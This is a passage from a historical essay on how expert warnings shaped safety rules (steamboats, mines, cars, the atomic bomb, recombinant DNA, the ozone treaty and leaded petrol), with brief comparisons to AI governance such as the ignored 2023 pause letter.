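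The order in which deaths, news coverage and research rise can help separate the two views. If deaths rise first, followed by news coverage and then research, experts are probably reacting to public alarm. If research grows first, it may have helped create the alarm. Cars fit the second pattern. De Haven published 24 years before the act, the death rate began rising only in the early 1960s, and publicity peaked with the hearings of 1966. Coal fits it too, since British research on dust began a quarter of a century before the Farmington disaster put miners on television. Steamboats, which Walker did not study, fit the first pattern better, since explosions had been killing people for 14 years when the Franklin Institute began its experiments.

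Walker's measures are crude. The count of technical publications includes work by experts who opposed regulation or blamed drivers, and Nader devoted a chapter to attacking what he called the traffic safety establishment. Congressional hearings also increase newspaper coverage, so coverage can be a result of political attention as well as a cause.

Walker explained the series of laws by how senators choose their causes. Senators have little time for new subjects because, as Adler and Wilkerson write, citing him, renewing expired programmes and responding to outside events crowd out other matters. When they have time, they look for a problem that affects many people, has solid evidence behind it and seems to have a simple solution. Car safety met all three conditions and proved very popular. Senators and their staff then looked for other hazards that the same kind of law could address, and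 had less need to argue about whether the federal government should set safety standards.

If Walker is right, advocates for the first law in such a series deserve some credit for the later ones, and the default view becomes more accurate once that law exists. But mine operators and the White House fought the 1969 act despite the precedent. A precedent also did not guarantee that officials would enforce later laws. Walker called enforcement of a dam safety law from the same period virtually non-existent.

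The next table compares how long it took to get detailed federal standards after each hazard became clear. The starting dates depend partly on judgment.

| Hazard | Plain by | Detailed standards | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1816 (*Washington* explosion) | 1852 | 36 years |
| Car design | 1930 (over 30,000 road deaths a year) | 1966 | 36 years |
| Mine explosions | 1907 (Monongah) | 1952 | 45 years |
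| Coal dust | 1943 (British compensation) | 1969 | 26 years |

Accidents were usually enough to make Congress pass a law. The acts of 1838 and 1910 needed little more, and both were weak. A disaster pressures legislators to act quickly, and a law with few details is the easiest kind to agree on. Accidents alone were not enough for the stronger laws, which depended on someone knowing what caused the deaths and which rule would prevent them. The Franklin Institute found that this knowledge was not enough either. It began to have an effect when people such as Guthrie, Moynihan and the West Virginia physicians took it to those who could use it.

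Unsafe car design and coal dust in miners' lungs also caused no single disaster like the *Moselle* explosion. The victims died separately, some in crashes that the police blamed on drivers and others at home, years after leaving the mine. In each case, researchers not only suggested a remedy but also linked the deaths to a common cause, and until they had made that link, the public had nothing to be outraged about.

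## What did physicists and biologists achieve by warning about their own research?

Steamboats and mines had already killed many people when engineers and doctors pressed for better laws. The physicists who built the atomic bomb and the biologists who first joined genes from different species warned mainly about harm that had not yet happened. They were also creating the danger themselves, and at first hardly anyone else understood it. In these ways they resemble worried AI researchers more closely than Harvey Wiley or the West Virginia physicians do.

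### The bomb and the civilian agency

Some physicists first tried to limit the danger by withholding their research. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian émigré, asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, recount that some journals agreed to hold papers back. Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers, took their absence as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed their government harder to act.

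In June 1945 seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, sent the War Department a report arguing against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. They predicted that other countries would soon build their own bombs, and that an unannounced attack would destroy the trust needed to prevent an arms race. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb before foreign observers in a desert or on a barren island.

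The Franck Report had no visible effect on how the United States used the bomb. On 1 June a government committee had already recommended using it as soon as possible and without warning, and in August the military did so. Officials also had contrary advice from four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, who could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Because the project was secret, Franck's group could not appeal to the public or to Congress.

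The physicists' forecast was more accurate than that of some American policymakers. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that these policymakers expected the United States to keep its monopoly on nuclear weapons indefinitely. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949.

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak more freely, and many opposed the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted and which reached Congress in October 1945. The bill would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission and an administrator, allowed military officers to hold these posts, and set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. The House committee responsible at first held only one day of hearings. Oppenheimer and other senior physicists supported the bill, but many younger scientists went to Washington to stop it. They founded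 the Federation of Atomic Scientists and briefed legislators and journalists.

Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, and President Truman came to support it. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave control to five full-time civilian commissioners.

The May–Johnson bill is good evidence of what Congress might have passed without the scientists. Congress would have passed some law anyway, because the government had to decide who would run the wartime laboratories and factories. The scientists' campaign therefore made little difference to whether a law passed, but it delayed the law by some months and helped change who was in charge. The scientists don't deserve all the credit, since White House budget officials also disliked the bill, which would have left the president with little control over the commission.

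The scientists had much less success in limiting secrecy. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Congress tightened McMahon's bill. The final act made whole categories of nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced them. According to Aidinoff and Kaiser, the FBI and the House Un-American Activities Committee then pursued the federation and smeared several of its members. Lawyers for the accused often could not see the relevant evidence because it was classified. The civilian agency survived, but some of the people who had campaigned for it lost much of their freedom to criticise it.

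Many of these scientists cared even more about international control. In early 1946 Oppenheimer and other advisers drew up a detailed plan for an international authority that would own uranium mines and run all the dangerous facilities. The United States presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, but neither government was willing to take the first risk, and the talks were deadlocked by the end of the year. Without the scientists, the American proposal would probably have been vaguer and would have failed as well.

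### The 1963 test ban

It is harder to say how much scientists contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Nuclear testing became a prominent issue in March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. One of the boat's crew died that September.

The chemist Linus Pauling helped to organise a petition against nuclear testing, signed by more than 9,000 scientists, and gave it to the United Nations in January 1958. In St Louis, scientists and volunteers collected children's baby teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that the body stores in bones and teeth much as it stores calcium. They found that levels had risen as testing increased. Scientists disagreed about what this meant. Edward Teller, who had helped to develop the hydrogen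 bomb, argued that the danger from fallout was very small.

The terms of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty could reflect public pressure or the superpowers' own interests. The treaty banned the tests that spread the most fallout, as the public wanted. It also allowed underground tests, which let both superpowers keep developing weapons and avoid settling their dispute over inspections on each other's territory.

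President Eisenhower offered the Soviet Union a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests alone in April 1959. President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, made a similar offer in September 1961. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, turned down both offers but accepted such a ban in July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis and during a worsening quarrel with China.

The missile crisis therefore cannot explain why the proposal existed. Fear of fallout had been strong for years, so it cannot explain why Khrushchev changed his mind. Scientists probably had most effect on the content of the offer, by making fallout a reason to ban some tests even if a complete ban was out of reach. The crisis and the superpowers' interests better explain the timing. Without the campaign against fallout, the crisis might have led only to measures such as the emergency communications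 link between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed on in June 1963, although the fishing boat would have alarmed people even without Pauling's petition.

The ban lasted, but both countries continued testing underground for almost three decades. Moving the tests out of sight removed much of the public pressure for a complete ban.

### From a telephone call to federal guidelines

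Biologists had more success with rules for their own laboratories. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* step, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, during the controversy that followed.

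By 1973 other researchers had found a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. Participants at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the academy asked Berg for help.

In July 1974 Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. The first might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. The letter also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting.

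Many scientists protested the pause, but Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* reports no known violation of it. The field was small, and most researchers depended on public grants and knew one another's work, so breaking the pause would have been hard to hide and damaging to a career.

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume the work. Fear of legislation affected the discussion from early on. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried about the recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists about their legal liability for accidents, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might get the final say over their experiments. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun. The next day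 they approved a provisional statement, with four or five votes against. Within about a day, an NIH committee adopted it at its first meeting as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they set required levels of physical and biological containment for each type of experiment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and protective clothing (P4). The biologist Sydney Brenner had promoted the idea of biological containment at Asilomar. At the middle level of biological containment, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

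The guidelines came less than two years after Berg's letter, while detailed federal rules for steamboat boilers had taken 36 years. They are also the clearest case so far of rules that would not have existed, at least in the 1970s, without worried researchers. No accident had alerted anyone else. Fredrickson recalls that, in the field's early years, scientists handled viruses on open benches and moved cultures by sucking them into glass tubes, with only a cotton plug to protect their mouths. The main alternative in 1975 was the existing rules for work on tumour viruses, which one of the expert panels at Asilomar thought would be enough for most experiments.

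But the guidelines were not legislation. NIH could enforce them by withdrawing grants, so it had little power over private companies. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff also objected that an agency should not regulate the research it paid for.

### Cambridge writes its own law

On the evening NIH announced the guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology should do such work in the city at all. Several scientists supported him, including the Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate George Wald. The city set up a review board and threatened a complete ban if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. The board met twice a week through the autumn, questioning scientists and hearing them debate.

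In February 1977 the city council passed an ordinance that let the research go ahead but required more than NIH did, including a local biohazards committee and regular inspections. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) reports that five other municipalities also adopted rules and that Maryland and New York passed state laws.

The biologists' warning did lead to binding law, though not the kind most of them wanted. Local politicians had not been at Asilomar, but they could act because scientists had warned the public of the danger and then openly disagreed about it. Without that disagreement, Cambridge would probably have left the matter to NIH. Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that the ordinance built the trust that helped Cambridge become a centre of the biotechnology industry. The industry might have grown there anyway because of the two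 universities, but the ordinance did not drive it away.

### The federal law that never came

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy in private. He first proposed a national commission to study the research, in a bill that passed the Senate in 1976 but did not pass the House. After the Cambridge hearings, Congress began to consider direct regulation. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that some form of federal legislation would eventually control the research. Cook-Deegan writes that in March 1977 people considered a law inevitable and argued only about its contents.

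None of the federal bills to regulate recombinant DNA research became law. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least 12 between 1976 and 1979, and Cook-Deegan counts 16. The 1977 prediction that Congress would regulate the research was therefore wrong. David Cavers wrote that a new food and drug law had seldom been in doubt, but he wrote this after Congress had passed it. A confident forecast that Congress is about to regulate a new technology is thus weak evidence that such legislation arrives on its own.

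Many scientists had at first wanted a federal law. In the spring of 1977, according to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, researchers asked Congress for uniform national rules because they feared that every university town would write its own. NIH staff had drafted a modest, temporary bill, mainly to make federal rules override local ones (pre-emption).

Kennedy's bill went much further, proposing an independent commission of 11 members, six of them non-biologists, to set safety standards and license laboratories. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, which was hostile to the bill, reported that violators could face fines of up to $10,000 a day. Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, told Fields that scientists reacted with "outrage" when they learned what was in the bill. More than two dozen scientific groups agreed on principles that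 would leave authority with the health department and give researchers a larger role. A House subcommittee's bill met most of these principles, so the societies were not against all legislation.

Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, reported that a number of the scientists who had first raised the alarm now thought the work could be completely safe and were trying to block the strictest provisions. Norton Zinder had told Berg's group in 1974 that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. Three years later, according to Time's *Doomsday*, he urged senators at a hearing to regulate research only "with extreme care and without haste".

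The biologists had scientific reasons to change their minds. Four years of experiments had produced no known harm, and in 1977 specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. The biologists also had an interest in believing this, since strict rules would slow their work. Susan Wright's history, *Molecular Politics* (1994), treats biomedical research as an "affected industry", and its chapter on these bills is called "Derailing Legislation".

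The scientists' lobbying was probably not enough on its own to stop a law. The National Library of Medicine attributes the failure to pass one to divisions in Congress, where some members wanted strict rules and penalties while others trusted scientists to regulate themselves or preferred to leave the matter to local governments. Kennedy put off action on his own bill in September 1977. The next year the two chambers disagreed about whether federal law should override local rules. The Harvard Crimson's *Playing to Win* reported that the House bill, which closely resembled one drafted by Harvard's lobbyists, would have overridden them, whereas Kennedy wanted to let places like Cambridge be stricter. Spivak and colleagues add that the technique's benefits were becoming obvious. By 1978 scientists had used it to make human insulin.

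The biologists' advocacy first made a statute likely and then helped to prevent one. Without their warning, Congress would have had little reason to consider a law in the 1970s. If they had given the warning but not opposed Kennedy's bill, Congress might well have passed something between his version and the House's. The guidelines contributed to both results by drawing legislators' attention to the research and by letting opponents say that detailed rules already existed.

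Britain took a middle course in 1978, when it required laboratories to notify the authorities before doing this kind of work. British scientists had the same evidence and many of the same worries, but ministers did not need a new act because a general 1974 law on safety at work already gave them the power to regulate.

### What the guidelines could and could not do

An incident in 1977 shows how the guidelines differed from the law Congress was considering. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier that NIH's committee had approved but its director had not yet certified. By Cook-Deegan's account, one of them knew of the problem by early February but did not destroy the bacteria until 19 March. The public learned of the incident in September from the journal *Science*. The university and NIH investigated and took no further action.

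Under Kennedy's bill, a similar breach could have led to heavy fines. But the uncertified carrier turned out to be safer than the permitted ones, so a strict law might have punished the researchers for a safer experiment. NIH could also punish breaches severely. After the physician Martin Cline put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980 without the necessary approval, he lost several grants and resigned as head of his department.

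NIH could revise its guidelines much more easily than Congress could amend a statute, which was one of Fredrickson's main reasons for preferring guidelines. NIH relaxed them from 1979 as evidence of safety built up. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines delayed research by two or three years at most. He also records that in 1980 and 1981 some of Asilomar's organisers supported proposals to abolish the oversight committee and make the remaining rules voluntary. The rules outlasted the support of their original advocates because NIH had taken responsibility for them. NIH also kept the committee, which later reviewed experiments in human gene therapy.

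### How much authority the scientists had

Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that scientists never held "unilateral sway" over these technologies. In their view, Asilomar's reputation as a triumph of self-government is misleading because the conference was only a small part of a longer process involving city councils, residents and officials. They draw the lesson that self-policing by researchers is never enough.

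The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. Generals, presidents and city councillors overruled or went beyond the scientists. But nobody has shown that the additional local rules prevented an accident that the NIH guidelines would have allowed. The research turned out much safer than its critics had feared, so no serious hazard ever tested the guidelines.

Vermeer gives the scientists more credit. He compares the governance of four technologies and asks which features made control possible.

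| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Military as well as civilian uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer attributes Asilomar's success to a small community that agreed on narrow, technical risks. He uses encryption to warn about what happens when such agreement breaks down. American officials restricted exports of strong encryption for two decades, but they could not stop the spread of knowledge and software, and they lost the trust of companies and researchers. They dismantled most of the controls soon after a critical 1996 report by the National Academies.

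Two of his judgments about genetic engineering are doubtful. He sees no military use for recombinant DNA because he treats biological weapons as a separate subject, but the Soviet Union used genetic engineering in a secret weapons programme. He also leaves out the failed federal bills, and so misses that the scientists at Asilomar agreed partly because they feared legislators would write the rules if they did not.

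Vermeer notes that AI developers ignored the 2023 letter calling for a pause, including many who had signed it. He blames the lack of consensus about the risks, but the source of funding is probably as important. In 1974 most of the researchers whom Berg asked to stop depended on public grants, and the agency that awarded many of them soon made his group's proposals a condition of funding. Private companies pay for most frontier AI development, so no funding agency can turn a voluntary pause into a rule.

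## Did atmospheric scientists produce the ozone treaty?

In June 1974, a month before Paul Berg's group asked biologists to pause some of their experiments, two chemists warned about a product that people used every day. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They were made by a few large chemical firms, which no funding agency could order to stop. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty to halve the use of the main CFCs. Nobody could yet identify a person the gases had harmed, so the protocol is the best candidate for a binding safety rule that experts obtained before the public had suffered.

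### How the warning became a treaty

Ozone (O₃) is a form of oxygen that, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, realised that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs. The gases drift upwards until strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), then loses it to a loose oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). The chlorine can then repeat the cycle, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Some CFCs last for a century, so the damage continues long after emissions stop.

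Rowland publicly demanded a ban on CFCs in spray cans. Many colleagues considered him an extremist (Grundmann 2002, *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*). But the press took up the cause and consumers began to avoid the cans. Companies could already offer them roll-on deodorants, pump sprays and cans that used butane (Grundmann 2018, *Ozone and climate governance*). In 1978 American federal agencies banned most aerosols containing CFCs. Congress had also amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that it could "reasonably" expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger health, without having to prove harm first.

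Then progress stalled. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, was wary of new regulation, and the science seemed to be getting less alarming. The National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and take "appropriate" measures but did not specify any.

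Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. Formal talks on limits opened in December 1986 and ended in Montreal the following September with a protocol that required developed countries to cut their use of the main CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1999. On 15 March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had also thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, announced that it would stop making them.

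### Haas and the network of experts

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known explanation of the treaty. He credited an epistemic community, which he defines in *Introduction* (Haas 1992) as a network of experts who share values, causal beliefs, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Such a network has the most influence when officials do not understand a problem and turn to experts for advice. It can make that influence last by getting its members into government agencies and international bodies.

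Haas (1992) argues in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* that a community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials affected both the timing and the stringency of CFC rules. They persuaded individuals and gained control of some of the channels through which governments made decisions. He thinks their influence on the United States and DuPont mattered most, because it changed the situation that every other government and firm had to respond to. He based this on more than 35 interviews and on files from the State Department and the UN Environment Programme.

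Robert Watson, a NASA scientist, fits the description well. In the early 1980s, six bodies published separate assessments of the ozone layer, and industry emphasized the differences between them. Watson told Grundmann that he set out to replace these assessments with a single international one. About 150 scientists produced the three-volume assessment in time for the negotiations.

This also means that there was hardly a united community before the mid-1980s. Grundmann credits the early progress to a few "advocacy scientists", especially Rowland, who combined their findings with political demands while other experts still disagreed. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, notes that Haas expected a true epistemic community, unlike an interest group, to withdraw or suspend its advice when faced with contrary evidence. Rowland was right to keep pressing for controls when the estimates of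 ozone loss fell, but he was acting as a campaigner. The two accounts are compatible if campaigners won the aerosol ban and a more organised network of experts then helped shape the treaty.

Haas's account is also partly circular. He counts officials who wanted controls as members of the community, so some of the influence he credits to the community is officials doing what they already wanted to do.

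Litfin (1994), in *Ozone discourses*, gives more weight to the people who interpreted the science for negotiators, whom she calls "knowledge brokers". The evidence was too uncertain to dictate a policy, so the way they presented it mattered a lot. According to India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct* (1995), a review of the book, Litfin thought scientists' influence on policy came from their authority and ability to persuade, not from the posts they held.

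The EPA's calculations are a good example. Computer models produced conflicting estimates of how much ozone would disappear, but the buildup of chlorine was much easier to calculate. Suppose that 1% of the CFCs in the atmosphere break down each year, and that the atmosphere already contains 15 years' worth of emissions at the current rate. The amount that breaks down each year then equals 15% of annual emissions, and the other 85% accumulates. Using more precise figures, EPA staff likewise calculated that emissions would have to fall by about 85% just to stop concentrations from rising. This made a freeze on emissions, which sounds cautious, look like a decision to let the problem grow. European governments could do the same arithmetic, but for years it did not persuade them. Litfin's account is better at explaining how American officials made their case than why some governments accepted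 it and others did not.

### What DuPont stood to gain

Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives chemical firms a much larger role. DuPont twice broke with other producers, accepting international limits on the growth of CFC emissions in 1986 and endorsing a complete phase-out in March 1988. CFCs brought in only 2% of its revenue, at below-average profit margins, and DuPont was better placed than smaller rivals to develop substitutes, for which a treaty would create a market. Falkner adds that the 1988 scientific report did not require any particular policy, so DuPont could have defended the Montreal compromise as sufficient, as most industries that used CFCs did.

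On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts in CFCs. The company reversed its position 20 days later. Its revenue and its lead in research had not changed in that time, but the scientific panel had released its report. The report best explains the timing of the reversal, and the small size of DuPont's CFC business explains why the company could afford it.

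DuPont led in substitutes partly because of the scientists' warnings. Falkner reports that it spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, after the first ozone scare, and revived the programme in 1986, when regulation again looked likely. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, adds that American firms expected ever stricter rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same costs. Their position resembled that of the large food manufacturers that supported a federal law in 1906. The American firms wanted a treaty only because earlier campaigns had made going without one worse for them.

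Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that advances in substitutes had made policy easier long before 1987. This is true of spray cans but less true of refrigeration, where in 1988 the industry did not expect to produce the main long-term replacement on a commercial scale before 1993.

Falkner's argument is much stronger for the years after the treaty. In the 1980s the United States wanted a stricter agreement than Europe did. By the early 1990s most European governments wanted to phase out HCFCs, a less harmful group of substitutes, sooner than the United States did. DuPont had invested heavily in HCFCs, while Britain's ICI had moved more decisively to chemicals without chlorine. France, whose main producer had also invested in HCFCs, sided with the Americans. The governments' positions followed their companies' investments more closely than the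 science, which was the same for all of them.

Firms that used CFCs also affected how quickly governments could tighten the rules. Electronics manufacturers had called CFC-113, a cleaning solvent, essential. Then AT&T and a smaller company announced a substitute made from a natural product, and other firms changed their processes so that circuit boards no longer needed cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

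The treaty lasted partly because its designers had made it easy to strengthen. DeSombre describes an unusual procedure by which two-thirds of the member countries can speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds even those that voted against it. With this procedure, governments turned the 50% cut by 1999 into a complete phase-out in developed countries by 1996. They added new chemicals through ordinary amendments. By 2022, according to the International Science Council, every country had ratified the protocol and 99% of the substances it controlled were out of use. Scientists contributed through the treaty's regular expert assessments. But firms that had invested in substitutes now wanted the ban on CFCs to last, so the ban did not depend on continued campaigning to survive.

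### What the ozone hole did

The treaty does not seem to have been another response to a disaster, although the ozone hole was discovered before the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the talks (*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005). No model had predicted the hole, and it might have had a natural cause. The first results of an expedition that linked it to chlorine came out about two weeks after the signing. Benedick told his delegation never to exaggerate the scientific case, because opponents would use any overstatement against them.

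Governments had signed the Vienna Convention before they knew about the hole, so the hole did not start the process either, but it probably made agreement more urgent. People had thought of ozone depletion as a slow thinning over many decades. Grundmann argues that the idea of a hole changed this and focused policymakers' attention. Negotiators could leave the hole out of their formal arguments and still know that legislators and voters at home had heard about it. Nobody can measure the hole's effect separately, because in the same two years Watson's group finished its assessment and American industry dropped its opposition to a treaty.

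The hole also differed from other focusing events, such as the *Moselle* explosion and the Elixir deaths, because nobody could have noticed it without instruments. According to Benedick, even satellites had missed it, because their computers were programmed to reject such low readings as errors. The British team at first hesitated to publish its numbers because they seemed so hard to believe.

The discovery of the ozone hole is evidence of how much governments depended on researchers, but not of what advocacy achieved, because the British team published its measurements without campaigning for a treaty. Estimating the effect of advocacy means asking what would have happened if nobody had used the same discoveries to demand new rules. Western Europe before 1987 was fairly close to that situation.

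### The same science in Washington, London and Paris

British scientists discovered the ozone hole, but their government was among the firmest opponents of controls. Benedick says that in 1985 the government stopped funding the Antarctic team for political reasons, and the American chemical manufacturers' association paid instead because its members wanted an answer. Company executives often sat on European delegations. During the talks, the Americans came across an official European Community instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, the French CFC producer.

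Industry's interests explain much of the difference between countries. Five firms in the United States, Germany, Britain and France dominated world CFC production. Benedick names nine other governments that were willing to act despite the uncertainty, including those of Canada, Norway and Sweden. None of the five firms was based in those nine countries. But this cannot explain why the United States acted early, because two of the five, including DuPont, were based there.

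American advocates had better legal tools than European advocates. The Clean Air Act did not require proof of harm, and it let them sue the government. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA in 1984 for failing to regulate CFCs and obtained a timetable for a decision. *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* (Morris, 2021) credits a petition by the environmental lawyer Alan Miller with forcing the agency to act long before the science was certain.

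American newspapers may also have paid more attention than German ones. Grundmann counted eight articles on the subject in *The New York Times* and two in the German press during the weeks before the Montreal signing. These numbers are small, and an American paper had an obvious reason to cover its own government's initiative.

In 1980 the European Community had adopted much weaker rules. It capped firms' capacity to make the two main CFCs and required a 30% cut in their use in aerosols. European plants had plenty of unused capacity, so production could still grow under the cap. These rules are the best evidence of what the large producing countries might have agreed to without the American campaign.

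In February 1987 Winfried Lang, who chaired the treaty talks, thought cuts of 10 to 20% over the next decade were the most governments would accept. The American delegation had begun by asking for about 95%, and the treaty required 50%. Advocates outside the talks may have helped persuade the Europeans to accept deeper cuts. Early that year American environmentalists went to Britain and prompted television interviews, press articles and questions in Parliament. In April the British government asked the State Department to restrain them, which suggests it found them effective.

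But Europe had another reason to soften its position. Three member states with consecutive turns as chair prepared the European Community's negotiating position. Britain left this group in mid-1987, and Germany, which was more willing to accept cuts, soon joined it. This coincidence of timing may have mattered as much as the television interviews.

The evidence that the scientists' campaign had an effect is strongest for timing, and spray cans are the clearest comparison. The United States had ended most use of CFCs in spray cans by the late 1970s. According to Falkner, most European Community countries were on course by the end of the 1980s to cut this use by 90% by the end of 1990. Cheap alternatives existed in both the United States and Europe throughout this period. The difference of about 12 years came from some mixture of the scientists' campaign, the public's response to it and American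 law.

Advocacy probably brought the treaty itself forward by only a few years. Firm evidence of ozone loss over populated areas appeared six months after the signing, so governments would most likely have agreed on some limits in the early 1990s without any campaign. Benedick told the Senate that the protocol was "by no means inevitable", but he had an interest in saying so, and his reasons concerned the obstacles in 1987, not what governments might have done a few years later. There is also good evidence that advocacy affected the treaty's content, because the weaker European proposals show what the alternative was. But the advocates' influence on content is hard to separate from that of American firms that wanted their rivals to face equal costs.

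### Why climate change went differently

Governments tried to repeat this success with climate change. In 1988 they set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which Grundmann describes as a close copy of Watson's ozone assessments. He argued in 2002 that they had copied the wrong thing, because governments had accepted strict limits on CFCs while scientists still disagreed, but had made only modest commitments on climate change despite a broad consensus. In his view, the IPCC's search for agreement discouraged scientists from campaigning as Rowland had, so sceptics dominated public debate in the United States.

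Benedick drew almost the opposite lesson. He had recommended such a panel, and thought governments would respect its findings more than those of a small, self-selected group. He blamed some environmental groups for exaggerating the danger after the hot summer of 1988. He said their alarmism provoked the affected industries, and that the public lost interest when the predicted disasters did not come soon.

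The comparison cannot show which of them is right, because climate change is a much harder problem. A few firms made CFCs, and the largest could give them up without much loss, while nearly every part of the economy produces greenhouse gases. In 2002 Grundmann played down this difference, pointing out that CFC producers had also fought regulation for almost 20 years and insisted that there were no affordable alternatives. By 2018 he had moved much closer to the view he had once criticised, calling ozone depletion a "tame" problem, one with an identifiable solution, and climate change a "wicked" one, which governments can manage but may never solve.

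If Grundmann's later work is right, the slow progress on climate change is only weak evidence against the effectiveness of scientific consensus or open campaigning. The American aerosol ban is better evidence that campaigning can work, because scientists helped to win it when there was no consensus and before anyone had found the ozone hole. However, consumers could easily replace the banned product.

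## When have expert warnings failed or led to bad law?

Most of the warnings described so far ended in a law, guidelines or a treaty, partly because such cases are easier to find than warnings that had no effect. In one well-documented case, a warning about leaded petrol produced no national law for almost half a century.

### The warnings about leaded petrol

Car engines with higher compression gave more power but tended to "knock" because the fuel ignited too early. In December 1921 researchers at Midgley's laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, discovered that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in each gallon stopped the knocking. According to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), treating a gallon would cost a penny. Sales began in February 1923. General Motors, its part-owner DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey soon sold the additive through a joint company, the Ethyl Corporation, whose name and advertising avoided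 the word "lead".

People had known since Roman times that lead was a poison. In October 1922 the chemistry professor William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz (1985) report in *A 'Gift of God'?* that one official wanted the service to run experiments. The head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year, and preferred to rely on industry data. When the surgeon general asked about safety, Midgley replied that the question had received "very serious consideration" but that there were no experimental data.

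General Motors then paid the Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. By August 1924 the Ethyl Corporation had the right to approve the bureau's papers before publication.

That October, tetraethyl lead killed or severely poisoned more than 80% of the 49 workers who processed it at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey. Many hallucinated, and five died within days. Reporters then learned of earlier deaths at DuPont and General Motors plants. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. Up to this point events followed the default view closely, as a visible disaster drew heavy press coverage and a quick response from cities and states.

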